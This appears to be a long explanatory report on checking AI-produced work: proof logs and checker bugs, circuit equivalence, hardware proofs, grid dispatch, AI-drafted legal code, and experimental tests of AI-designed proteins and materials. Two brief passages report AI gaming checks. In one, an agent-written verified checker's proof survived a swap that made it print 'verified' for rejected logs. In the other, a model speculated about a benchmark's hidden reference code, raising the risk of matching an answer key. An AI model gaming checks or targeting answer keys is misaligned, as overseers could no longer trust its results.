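Some older log formats left the checker to find the relevant rules. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking a log that lists them can now take less time than solving the problem. But the logs can be enormous. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) mentions one of almost 200 terabytes, for a theorem about coloring whole numbers with two colors. For another large proof, the researchers stored none of their logs, so a skeptic would have to repeat the entire computation. Checking the log while the solver is still writing it avoids the storage, but outsiders then have to trust whoever ran the checker.

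Solvers and checkers also have bugs. Philipp found that clasp, a widely used solver, could report a solution as optimal when a better one existed. The proof checker drat-trim read −010 as −8 because it treated the leading zero as a sign of base-8 notation, and so accepted a false proof. Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given. A checker therefore has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

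Philipp had AI agents write new checkers, along with proofs that the checkers are sound. People reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. On a single processor thread, one of the new checkers was as fast as the fastest unverified one. But when Philipp tested a checker by swapping two commands at the end, its proof still went through, even though the program now printed "verified" for every log it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict and froze the few lines that print it.

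### Checking that two circuits do the same thing

Chip designers often want to replace a circuit with one that is smaller or uses less power but behaves exactly the same. The old circuit can then serve as the specification, as the original program does for a translated one. For example, "(*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*)" takes three logic gates, while "*a* AND (*b* OR *c*)" takes two. Someone can check that they are equivalent by trying all eight combinations of inputs.

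A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to test. An equivalence checker instead connects the same inputs to the two circuits being compared and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that produces a 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent, and others can confirm this by checking the proof log.

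Most chips also have registers, which store values from one clock cycle to the next. If two circuits have the same registers and start in the same state, a checker only needs to compare the logic that feeds each register and each output. *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (2026) relies on this method to check AI agents' rewrites of ABC, a program that optimizes circuits. After every change to ABC's code, an equivalence checker compared the circuits before and after optimization. Without this check, a faulty rewrite could have produced a broken circuit that scored well because it was smaller. The method is sound there because the new code does not move registers. The check covers only the circuits the agents tested, so each new circuit needs its own.

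In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI models. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best correct versions (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" before engineers integrated it into an upcoming TPU, but does not specify the methods. The gain was modest because the tools that turn circuit descriptions into gates found the same saving independently. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its next-generation TPU contained an AlphaEvolve circuit that the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive. Equivalence checking is particularly useful for such a circuit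 because it lets engineers accept the design without understanding why it works.

### AI proofs about new circuits

A new design has no existing circuit to be checked against, so someone has to specify what it should do. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes research in which language models propose intermediate claims about a circuit and a formal tool checks whether they are true.

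In *Rtl2lean*, Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to six small designs in SystemVerilog, an extension of the circuit-description language Verilog. Their system translates a design into a Lean function that takes the current state and inputs and returns the next state. It then generates basic facts about that function, and a language model suggests further lemmas when a proof gets stuck. Lean accepted all 403 theorems.

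Only 45 of those theorems stated high-level properties of the designs, and the other 358 were supporting lemmas. Some of the theorems are very easy. One states that a counter keeps its value when its reset and enable signals are both off. The paper's example of an invariant is that an 8-bit counter stays below 256, which is true of any 8-bit number. The proofs also apply to the Lean translation of a design, so an error in the translator could leave a fault in the real circuit undetected.

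In other projects, the AI writes more of the specification. The agent in *CircuitProver* (2026) turns an ordinary-language description into a formal specification and then proves that the circuit meets it. The customer still has to check the specification against the description. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, 2026) makes this check easier. The AI proposes one design decision at a time, and another program applies each decision only after verifying it. The record of these decisions lets a reader trace every line of the circuit's code back to a requirement.

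Companies are also trying this on commercial chips. Harmonic says in *Aristotle* that its AI found bugs 110,000 clock cycles deep in a design by the chipmaker Tensordyne, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. Such bugs are hard to find by simulation, which has to run for a long time with the right inputs.

### Structures and machines

A circuit's designers can describe its logic exactly, but nobody can describe a steel bracket exactly. Suppose an AI designs a bar that sticks out from a wall and must bend by no more than 10 millimeters under a load. For a load *F* at the free end, a bar with length *L*, width *b*, thickness *h* and stiffness *E* bends by approximately

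4*FL*³ / (*Ebh*³)

A steel bar fixed to a wall at one end, 50 centimeters long, 4 wide and 2 thick, bends by about 7.8 millimeters under a load of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person, and passes the design check. If the factory makes the bar 10 percent too thin, it bends by about 10.7 millimeters and fails. The calculation also assumes that the wall does not give way.

For more complicated shapes, engineers use a simulation that divides the part into small elements and calculates the forces between them. They first must check that the elements are small enough. Suppose the highest calculated stress is 160 units, then 172 when they halve the size of the elements, and 175 when they halve it again. The change has shrunk from 12 to 3, and if it keeps shrinking by the same factor, the result will settle near 176. This shows that the computer is solving its equations accurately,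 but only measurements on real parts can show whether the equations describe the material, joints and loads well enough.

Simulation errors become more dangerous when an AI searches through many designs. Suppose 1,000 shapes are equally strong, and the simulation's estimate of each one's strength is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percent. The shape that looks strongest will on average appear about 16 percent stronger than it is. Engineers can correct for this by building and testing the chosen part, since the physical test does not share the simulation's errors. Designs for new molecules and materials depend even more on experiments.

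AlphaEvolve designed quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations, for Google's Willow processor, and researchers ran them on it to simulate molecules. Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, reports that these circuits had one-tenth the error of earlier, conventionally optimized ones. The runs are evidence of how the circuits perform under the conditions tested, but they don't prove that the circuits would work as well on another processor.

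### Dispatching electricity

Grid operators regularly decide how much power each plant should produce. Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts. A distant plant produces power at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it can carry only 60 megawatts. A local plant can produce up to 80 megawatts at $50. The AI recommends 60 megawatts from the distant plant and 40 from the local one, at a cost of $3,200 an hour.

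If the plants produce *r* and *l* megawatts, the cost in dollars is 20*r* + 50*l* = 50(*r* + *l*) − 30*r*. Since *r* + *l* is 100 and *r* is at most 60, the cost is at least $5,000 − $1,800 = $3,200. The operator can check this by hand.

Real grids are harder to optimize because voltages and power flows obey nonlinear equations. An optimizer can replace these equations with looser conditions that every workable plan satisfies. The lowest cost under the looser conditions is a lower bound on the cost of any workable plan. If that bound is $3,150 an hour and the recommended plan costs $3,200, the plan costs at most $50 an hour more than necessary.

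AI can also speed up the search for plans. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve helped a neural network find feasible solutions to the full equations in more than 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent. A feasible plan satisfies the equations and limits but may still be expensive. A program can test each proposal by putting its numbers into the equations, and send any that fail to a slower conventional solver.

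Ammann says that using AI to balance the grid requires quantitative assurances of safety. Her program once invited teams to build AI products with such guarantees for energy networks. It has since changed the scope of that work and is starting with applications in cybersecurity.

Even a perfect certificate would leave decisions to the operator. Suppose a storm is approaching the line from the distant plant. The operator could cut the distant plant's output and the city's demand by 30 megawatts each, but cutting demand means switching off customers. A less drastic choice is to take only 30 megawatts over the line and 70 from the local plant, so that the city would suddenly lose 30 megawatts instead of 60 if the line failed. This plan costs $4,100 an hour, and the operator can tell from the cheaper plan's certificate that $900 of that is for the extra caution.

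Operators can write some of this caution into the specification, for example by requiring the grid to survive the failure of any single line. No plan for this city could meet that requirement, because the local plant can supply only 80 of the 100 megawatts. Someone would have to decide whether to pay for a backup plant, ask a factory to use less power during the storm, or accept the risk of a blackout. Automatic controllers would handle the first seconds after a failure, but the operator would have to decide beforehand which neighborhoods should lose power first.

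## Drafting law as executable rules

A list of neighborhoods to disconnect first is a rule about people, and governments usually write such rules as laws or regulations. Officials apply many of them with software. Someone reads the law and writes a program that works out who gets a pension or owes a tax. Rules as code means publishing or drafting the rules themselves in a form that a computer can execute. An AI could write this code, and lawyers could examine it before officials use it to decide anyone's case.

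### From a provision to a program

Suppose a law says that "a person over 65 with monthly income below 1,000 receives 200". The drafter starts by marking what each part of the text does. "Over 65" and "income below 1,000" are conditions, and "income" needs a definition, which may be in another law. The law might also say that prisoners receive nothing, which is an exception, and that the benefits office may pay people with higher incomes in cases of special hardship. The hardship rule gives officials discretion, so the program should send those cases to an official.

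To turn the conditions into code, the drafter has to answer questions that a reader could easily pass over:

- Is someone "over 65" from the day after their 65th birthday or from their 66th? The difference is worth about 2,400 to each person.
- Does the office check a person's age on the day they apply, on the first of the month or on the day of payment?
- Is income counted before or after tax? Someone with 1,100 before tax and 950 after it qualifies only on the second reading.
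- Does the 200 itself count as income? If so, someone who earns 900 has 1,100 after the first payment, loses the benefit the next month and qualifies again the month after that.

Other provisions or court decisions may answer some of these questions. The drafter should take any that remain to the ministry or the legislature, because a programmer who picks an answer is making policy.

Next, the drafter tests the code on sample cases, including some that officials or courts have already decided. Lawyers then read each provision beside the lines that encode it, so they can check the translation one provision at a time. Pairing them this way also shows which lines to change when the legislature amends a provision.

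### What a checker finds

Without the prisoner and hardship rules, the finished program is short:

```
if age > 65 and income < 1000: benefit = 200
otherwise: benefit = 0
```

Suppose the ministry also requires that earning more never leaves anyone with less money overall. A solver can search for two people over 65 who violate this requirement. It finds one who earns 999 and has 1,199 with the benefit, and another who earns 1,001, gets no benefit and has 1,001. Earning 2 more leaves a person with 198 less. The ministry has to state the requirement, but it doesn't have to tell the solver which incomes to try.

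The program is a faithful translation, so the fault, if it is one, is in the law. The legislature could remove the drop by withdrawing the benefit gradually, by half of every additional unit of income. The withdrawal could start at 1,000 or at 600, with these effects on what a person has in total:

| Monthly income | Law as written | Withdrawal from 1,000 | Withdrawal from 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
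| 600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 999 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 999.50 |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,200.50 | 1,001 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Both versions pass the check. The first costs the government more, and the second takes money from people with incomes between 600 and 1,000. The legislature has to choose one of them or accept the drop.

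### Catala and OpenFisca

Statutes tend to give a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes many pages later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built around this pattern. The drafter writes a default and then the exceptions that override it. In the example, the default is that a person receives nothing, receiving 200 is an exception to that default, and the prisoner rule is an exception to receiving 200. Each exception can stay beside the provision that creates it, so the code follows the order of the law.

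*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes three possible results of running a Catala program: a value, a conflict or a gap. If the drafter forgets to rank the prisoner rule above the benefit rule, the program finds both 200 and 0 for a 70-year-old prisoner with no income, and reports a conflict. If the law pays 200 to people with incomes below 1,000 and nothing to people with incomes above 1,000, the program reports a gap for someone with exactly 1,000. An ordinary program would probably return a number in both cases, and nobody would notice the problem. A person still has to determine whether the error is in the law or the encoding.

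Researchers used Catala to encode the law on French family benefits. *Closing the Loop* reports that this exposed a bug in the software of the agency that pays the benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) instead reports that the Catala program agreed with the official simulator and that the mistake was a rule missing from OpenFisca. In both accounts, encoding the law a second time revealed an error in an existing program.

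OpenFisca is an open-source platform that the French government developed in 2011. Policy experts and developers encode tax and benefit rules on it for other programs to use. One such program is Mes Aides, a French social benefits simulator, according to Digital Government Hub, an online library on public benefits. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, also lists a version for Barcelona. France's National Assembly has its own OpenFisca-based tool, LexImpact, which members of parliament use to estimate the effects of tax and benefit changes (modparl, in *From Paris*, describes its development). These tools give estimates, so an error may mislead a family or a legislator but does not by itself stop a payment.

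### How well AI drafts rules

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes experiments by the Beeck Center and the Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University. The experiments covered two US programs: SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health coverage. In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 228 requests about eligibility using state policy manuals. Two reviewers who were not experts in the states' policies scored the answers from 1 to 5. The averages for each state and program ranged from about 4.2 to 5 for accuracy, but only from 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness. Incompleteness is a serious weakness in a draft law or program, since someone can lose their benefits if an exemption is omitted.

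In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o a template and asked it to fill in the SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. To check its answers, they took the correct values from the states' manuals by hand. Without the manuals, the model got none of the income and asset limits right. With relevant passages from the manuals, it got nearly everything right. One of the remaining errors occurred because the model lacked the passage it needed and answered anyway.

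The Georgetown researchers also had GPT-4o write programs that decide who has to register for work under Georgia's SNAP rules. They judged the results themselves because they had no test cases written by policy experts. A short prompt produced a program with incorrect results, and a detailed prompt produced a partly correct one. A third method, which went from a summary to an outline to code, did worse than the detailed prompt. Its outline exempted every caretaker, although the policy exempts only those caring for an incapacitated person or a child under six, and the final program did not run. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

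Translation into Catala has had some success by a weaker standard. In *Closing the Loop*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger report that GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8 percent of the time. This means only that the code followed the rules of the language, which a program that pays everyone 200 could also do.

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced the SARA dataset, which researchers have used to study logic programs more closely. It contains nine sections of the US tax code and several hundred invented cases, including 100 where the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. People translated all the statutes and cases into Prolog, a logic programming language, and the output of these programs serves as the correct answers.

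Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three methods on the 100 tax calculations. The model either calculated the tax directly, translated the statutes and the facts into Prolog for a solver to run, or translated only the facts and used the human-written statutes. In the last method, it also saw five similar cases that people had translated. An answer had to be correct to the nearest dollar:

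| Model | AI calculates directly | AI translates statutes and facts | People translate statutes, AI translates facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong, 30 unanswered | 87 right, 8 wrong, 5 unanswered |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong, 10 unanswered | 81 right, 13 wrong, 6 unanswered |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong, 34 unanswered | 86 right, 9 wrong, 5 unanswered |

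All three models gave fewer wrong answers with the solver, partly because a program that fails to run gives no answer. When the models had to translate the statutes too, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also gave fewer right answers. Accepting only answers that two methods agreed on was safer still. When GPT-4.1's direct calculation had to match the result from the human-written statutes, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 unanswered.

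These results support having people approve one encoding of a statute and letting AI apply it to many cases. But SARA uses statutes that were edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, so the test leaves out the hardest part of encoding a real law.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) found another advantage of solvers. Language models often concluded that a legal text implied a statement when the text left the matter open. A solver working from a logical translation was more likely to report that there was not enough information to decide. This helps drafters because it identifies a question the law does not settle.

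In *Law And Order* (2026), AI translates tax forms and their instructions into a program, then repairs the program wherever its results differ from those of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax-preparation package. The final test used separate returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which human experts wrote and a company's tax software verified. The share of returns calculated correctly ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model. Tax forms are a favorable case because the tax authority has already turned the statute into numbered steps.

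### Consistency, past decisions and the law

Someone who reports that encoded law has "passed a check" could mean that the code is consistent, that it agrees with decided cases, or that it states the law correctly, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

A solver can test whether rules are consistent without information about how officials apply them. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) encodes financial regulations and uses a solver to check whether all the rules can hold at once. If they can't, the system revises the encoding until they can. This removes translation mistakes, but it could also hide a real contradiction in the law. The test is also easy to pass, because the rules only need to hold together in one situation. The benefit rule and the prisoner rule would pass even if nobody had ranked them, since they conflict only for prisoners over 65 with low incomes.

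Agreement with decided cases is stronger evidence. Bae reports that Mlang, a modern compiler for the French tax code, passed all 476 usable cases from the tax administration's private tests for 2018. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares AI-written models with the ones that Dutch citizens and businesses use to comply with environmental rules. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the new code, but the new code has to repeat any old mistakes to pass, as a translated program does.

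Bae's own study shows how much it matters which answers are treated as correct. Korean law gives tax and other benefits to small and medium enterprises, and listed companies disclose every year whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program that applies the legal test, and its results agreed with 89.1 percent of 10,901 disclosures. In the three years when one transitional provision mattered most, including it raised agreement from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. The provision was in the notes at the end of an amendment, so a drafter who encoded only the main text would have missed it.

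Bae then had AI models write the same program. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's program in 98.9 percent of cases but with the companies' disclosures in only 89.0 percent. A researcher who used only the first comparison would have thought the AI's work nearly perfect. Some of the disagreement with the disclosures probably comes from facts missing from the data, such as who owns a company, and some may come from the companies' own mistakes. In a related test on German hospital rules, one response included speculation about "the benchmark author's reference code". Bae warns that an AI that suspects there is a hidden answer key may try to match it instead of following the law.

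Neither kind of check can establish that code states the law correctly when lawyers disagree about what the law means. The Korean transitional provision let certain companies keep their status until March 31, 2018, and excluded them from an ordinary three-year grace period. It is unclear whether they could use the grace period after that date. The two readings give different results for 189 of the yearly disclosures, and 130 of those fit the stricter reading, which a practicing lawyer also preferred. The disclosures had looked more evenly split until Bae corrected errors in the data. They are evidence of how people understood the provision, but no court has decided the question, and one could still adopt the other reading.

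### Who decides what the law means

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) argues that every encoding of a law is an interpretation, and that only courts can give an authoritative one. It describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 percent matched in meaning. Some of this disagreement reflects coding style. Bae notes that coders differed less when they first agreed on key terms.

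The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raised a broader objection in her 2020 essay *Code-Driven Law*. When an official applies a written law, the person affected can argue for a different reading, and a court can decide. A program applies one interpretation to everyone before anyone can contest it. If the benefits office's program counts people as "over 65" only from their 66th birthday, it refuses every 65-year-old until one of them discovers this interpretation and challenges it. Hildebrandt also worries that code freezes the meaning of a law that courts would otherwise adapt to new circumstances.

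Some legal standards are applied differently over time even though their wording stays the same. German hospitals generally have to perform a minimum number of certain operations to be allowed to offer them, but insurers' decisions also depend on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast. In Bae's data, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 percent over four years, a change that a program with a fixed threshold could not have reproduced.

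Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency automates a rule that has no basis in law. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each two-week period. From 2015, the government instead took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and demanded repayment if the result was higher than what they had reported. Under the benefit in the example, someone over 65 who earns 2,400 a month for half the year and nothing for the other half is entitled to 200 in each of the six months without income. But their average income is 1,200 a month, so a program using the Robodebt method would wrongly demand back all 1,200 they had received in benefits.

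In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A consistency check would have missed the problem, because the program could average incomes correctly and still break the law. A lawyer comparing the averaging step with the statute would have found it. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Legal review therefore protects people only if the reviewers can stop a program from running.

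Supporters of rules as code reply that code doesn't have to replace the written law or decide every case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code, and that provisions requiring judgment need a human decision-maker. It proposes pairing coded rules with references to the rest of the law, including court decisions. The benefits program could send every hardship claim to an official, name the provision behind each refusal, and state that the written law prevails if the code differs from it. A court could then correct the code as it would correct an official.

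This is a good answer for rules that are mostly dates and arithmetic, if people can appeal cheaply and the agency corrects the program for everyone once one person wins. It is much less convincing for standards such as "substantial doubts", where little would be left to encode. Hildebrandt's objection also applies to agencies that keep their programs secret, because those programs contain interpretations too. The Georgetown researchers note that no US government agency publishes the code it uses to decide who is eligible for benefits. Publishing it would at least let people see which interpretations it contains.

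AI could also help find disputed readings before a law takes effect. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had language models encode the same EU provisions several times and used a solver to look for disagreements between the versions, much as the AI did with the two drafts of the park rule. For the benefit rule, the solver could return the case of a woman aged 65 and a half, and the legislature could then specify in the law whether she should receive the 200.

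## Hypotheses and designs that only an experiment can check

Someone has to try a drug to find out whether it slows a disease, whereas a legislature can settle what "over 65" means by deciding it. An AI can still finish its part by handing over a product, such as a hypothesis, a molecule or a recipe for a material, along with a description of the test the product should pass.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where verifying a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Chance can make a useless drug look effective or an effective one look useless. A result also applies only to the conditions tested, so a drug that works in mice may not work in people. And testing is an action that can cause harm, since an untested drug can injure the first person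 who takes it.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, each stating that a certain drug slows a certain disease, and 50 of them are true. Researchers check them all with a test that has 80 percent power, meaning it detects 80 percent of real effects, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. 40 of the 50 true hypotheses pass, along with about 48 of the 950 false ones, so fewer than half of the hypotheses that pass are true.

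Odds make the calculation easier to extend to repeated tests. Before the first test, the odds that a given hypothesis is true are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A true hypothesis is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely to pass as a false one, so a pass raises the odds to 16 to 19. If the researchers repeat the test independently, a second pass raises them to 256 to 19.

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
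|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| Passed two tests | 32 | about 2 | 93% |

The two rounds also discard 18 true hypotheses, some of which might have led to useful treatments.

The value of a pass depends on how often the producer's hypotheses are true. If a better AI had proposed 250 true ones, a single test would pass 200 of them and about 38 false ones, so 84 percent of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. A customer relying on an experiment therefore needs some idea of the producer's track record, whereas a proof accepted by a sound checker is equally good however often the producer is wrong.

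### Rules for a fair test

These figures hold only if the researchers decide in advance what counts as success. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated signs of health and call a drug effective if any one of them improves. A useless drug then passes with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so around 610 of the 950 false hypotheses pass. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the outcome they will measure, the number of patients and the threshold for success before anyone sees the results.

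They also have to count every attempt. If an AI proposed 1,000 useless drugs, about 50 would still pass by chance, and a reader who saw only those would think the AI was very good. This matters more as AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, because the number of lucky passes grows with the number of attempts.

Researchers could remove most of the false hypotheses that passed by luck by repeating the test for only the 88 that passed. If each test costs $1,000, the repetitions add $88,000 to the original $1 million and leave about two false hypotheses. Making the original test stricter would cost much more. To keep the chance of even one false pass near 5 percent, researchers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.005 percent, which takes at least three times as many measurements for each of the 1,000 hypotheses.

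But the repetition has to be independent. Suppose half of the 48 false passes came from a contaminated batch of cells. If the same laboratory repeats the test with the same batch, those 24 pass again, and the final list contains 32 true hypotheses and about 25 false ones. Another laboratory with its own cells would probably have rejected them.

### Predicting structures that someone has already measured

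The CASP contests, which structural biologists have run every two years since 1994, follow most of these rules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give contestants only the amino acid sequences. Contestants submit their predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors score them all, so no team can adjust a prediction to fit the answer or leave out its failures.

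One of the contest's main scores, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the protein a prediction puts in nearly the right place. Scores of about 90 are roughly comparable to laboratory results. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 across all proteins and 87 on the hardest group. This is strong evidence of its accuracy because the answers were hidden and the proteins varied widely. The evidence applies less to proteins that keep changing shape, since the contest compared each prediction with a fixed structure.

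### Designed proteins, antibodies and viruses

A new design has no known answer to compare it with, so someone has to make it and measure what it does. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test with minibinders, small proteins designed to bind to a target protein. Two Claude models chose where the minibinders should attach to each target, ran publicly available design programs and selected the most promising candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The success rate ranged from 22.6 to 35.1 percent, depending on the model and how it worked.

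Because Anthropic reported the number of attempts, readers can judge how much luck might have contributed. If the test wrongly passed 5 percent of designs that did not bind, these false positives would account for at most 66 of the 354 successes. Anthropic also published its failures, including a bacterial protein for which none of the 90 designs was a confirmed success. It left out a sixteenth target because the data were inconclusive, and it plans further measurements to confirm the results.

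Anthropic compares its results with a typical success rate of 10 to 15 percent, but that figure comes from other projects with a different mix of targets, some of which may have been harder. A comparison on the same target is more informative. For the protein RBX1, 40 percent of one model's designs succeeded, compared with 3.7 percent of designs in an earlier competition. Even a protein that binds tightly may fail as a medicine, because it may be toxic or not reach the diseased tissue.

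Antibodies, which the immune system uses to recognize invaders and many medicines imitate, have been harder to design from scratch. In 2025 the startup Chai Discovery reported testing at most 20 antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model for each of 52 targets. The company said that nearly 16 percent of the designs bound to their targets and that it found at least one that worked for half of the targets.

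Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. That is roughly 5 percent, the same as the share of true hypotheses in the drug example, but the successes are much more convincing. A useless drug can easily seem to help by chance, whereas a useless design is very unlikely to yield a virus that multiplies and carries the designed genome. If the test wrongly passed only one bad design in 10,000 and still detected 80 percent of good ones, a single pass would raise the odds that a design works from 1 to 19 to more than 400 to 1. A good enough test can therefore make up for a producer that is usually wrong.

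### Suggested treatments

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, in which several AI agents propose and criticize hypotheses, also suggested repurposing existing drugs to treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Human researchers picked five of the suggestions, and three were effective in tests on cells, according to GeekWeek's Polish report *Cyfrowi chemicy z intuicją. Agenci AI drastycznie skracają odkrywanie leków*.

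Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 percent. They are also weak evidence about the rest of the list, because people chose which five to test. A drug that kills leukemia cells in a dish may do so only at doses that would poison the patient.

Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to identify vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a possible treatment for liver scarring. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 91 percent reduction in changes to how cells package their DNA, in tests on organoids (small lab-grown tissues). This does not mean that the drug would reduce a patient's scarring by 91 percent.

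Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed ripasudil, a drug that Japan has approved for glaucoma, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Retinal cells treated with the drug cleared away debris better, according to laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*. This supports the mechanism Robin had proposed. Only clinical trials, which take years, can show whether the drug preserves sight.

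laSexta also reports that Co-Scientist independently arrived at an unpublished hypothesis about how bacteria resist antimicrobial drugs. Like a CASP contest, this compared the AI's answer with one that people already had. But it was a single case, and such a comparison is only as good as the secrecy of the answer.

### The A-Lab dispute

Materials databases contain far more predictions than chemists can test. Google DeepMind's GNoME project alone predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. "Stable" means that, according to a calculation, the crystal could not lower its energy by splitting into other compounds.

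Researchers in Berkeley built A-Lab to test such predictions automatically. Its robots mix and heat powders, then record how the product scatters X-rays. A program compares the pattern with the one expected from the target crystal to determine whether the attempt succeeded, and changes the recipe if it did not. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

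Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials were new. Much of the disagreement concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, like black and white pieces on alternate squares of a chessboard, while in a disordered one the elements share the positions at random. The databases had predicted ordered crystals, but Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which the same elements were disordered.

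The X-ray patterns of the two forms can be very similar, so a good match with the target is not enough. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known materials explain the data less well. They found automated analysis of these patterns too unreliable to establish this without supervision. The program that interprets the measurements is part of the trusted base, as a proof checker is.

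According to Chemistry World, Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyze the samples better but that his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The team later reanalyzed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, the team members report that the program had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases and that the other four were inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and they explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

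The corrected count is 36 of 57 targets. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that this count includes partly disordered versions of a target. The two sides are therefore partly applying different specifications. The correction supports the claim that the robots usually made something close to what the team wanted, but it does not restore the claim that drew attention in 2023, that a machine had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science.

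Di Gianluca and colleagues ran their own test under a stricter definition. They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, and melted the ingredients together. Only eight formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal with the same composition. Three of the eight were already known, which the researchers learned only from a more thorough literature search. Two more were partly known, one of them because a 1974 paper had listed its composition but not its structure. The other three were new by the strictest standard.

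The X-ray experiments could not determine whether the iron and cobalt atoms were ordered in two of the compounds, because the two elements differ by only one electron per atom and scatter X-rays almost identically.

The researchers then looked for what the successes had in common. Eleven compounds had a low predicted risk of disorder, appeared stable in one of the databases and passed a calculation of whether their vibrating atoms would stay in place. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers identified this combination of criteria after seeing the results, so its success rate as a filter for new compounds may be much lower.

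Success also depends heavily on what chemists try to make. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that kept to one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 predicted compounds. Another project tried to make 15 candidate sulfides and selenides, and none formed. A single success rate for "AI-predicted materials" would hide this difference. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that each study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

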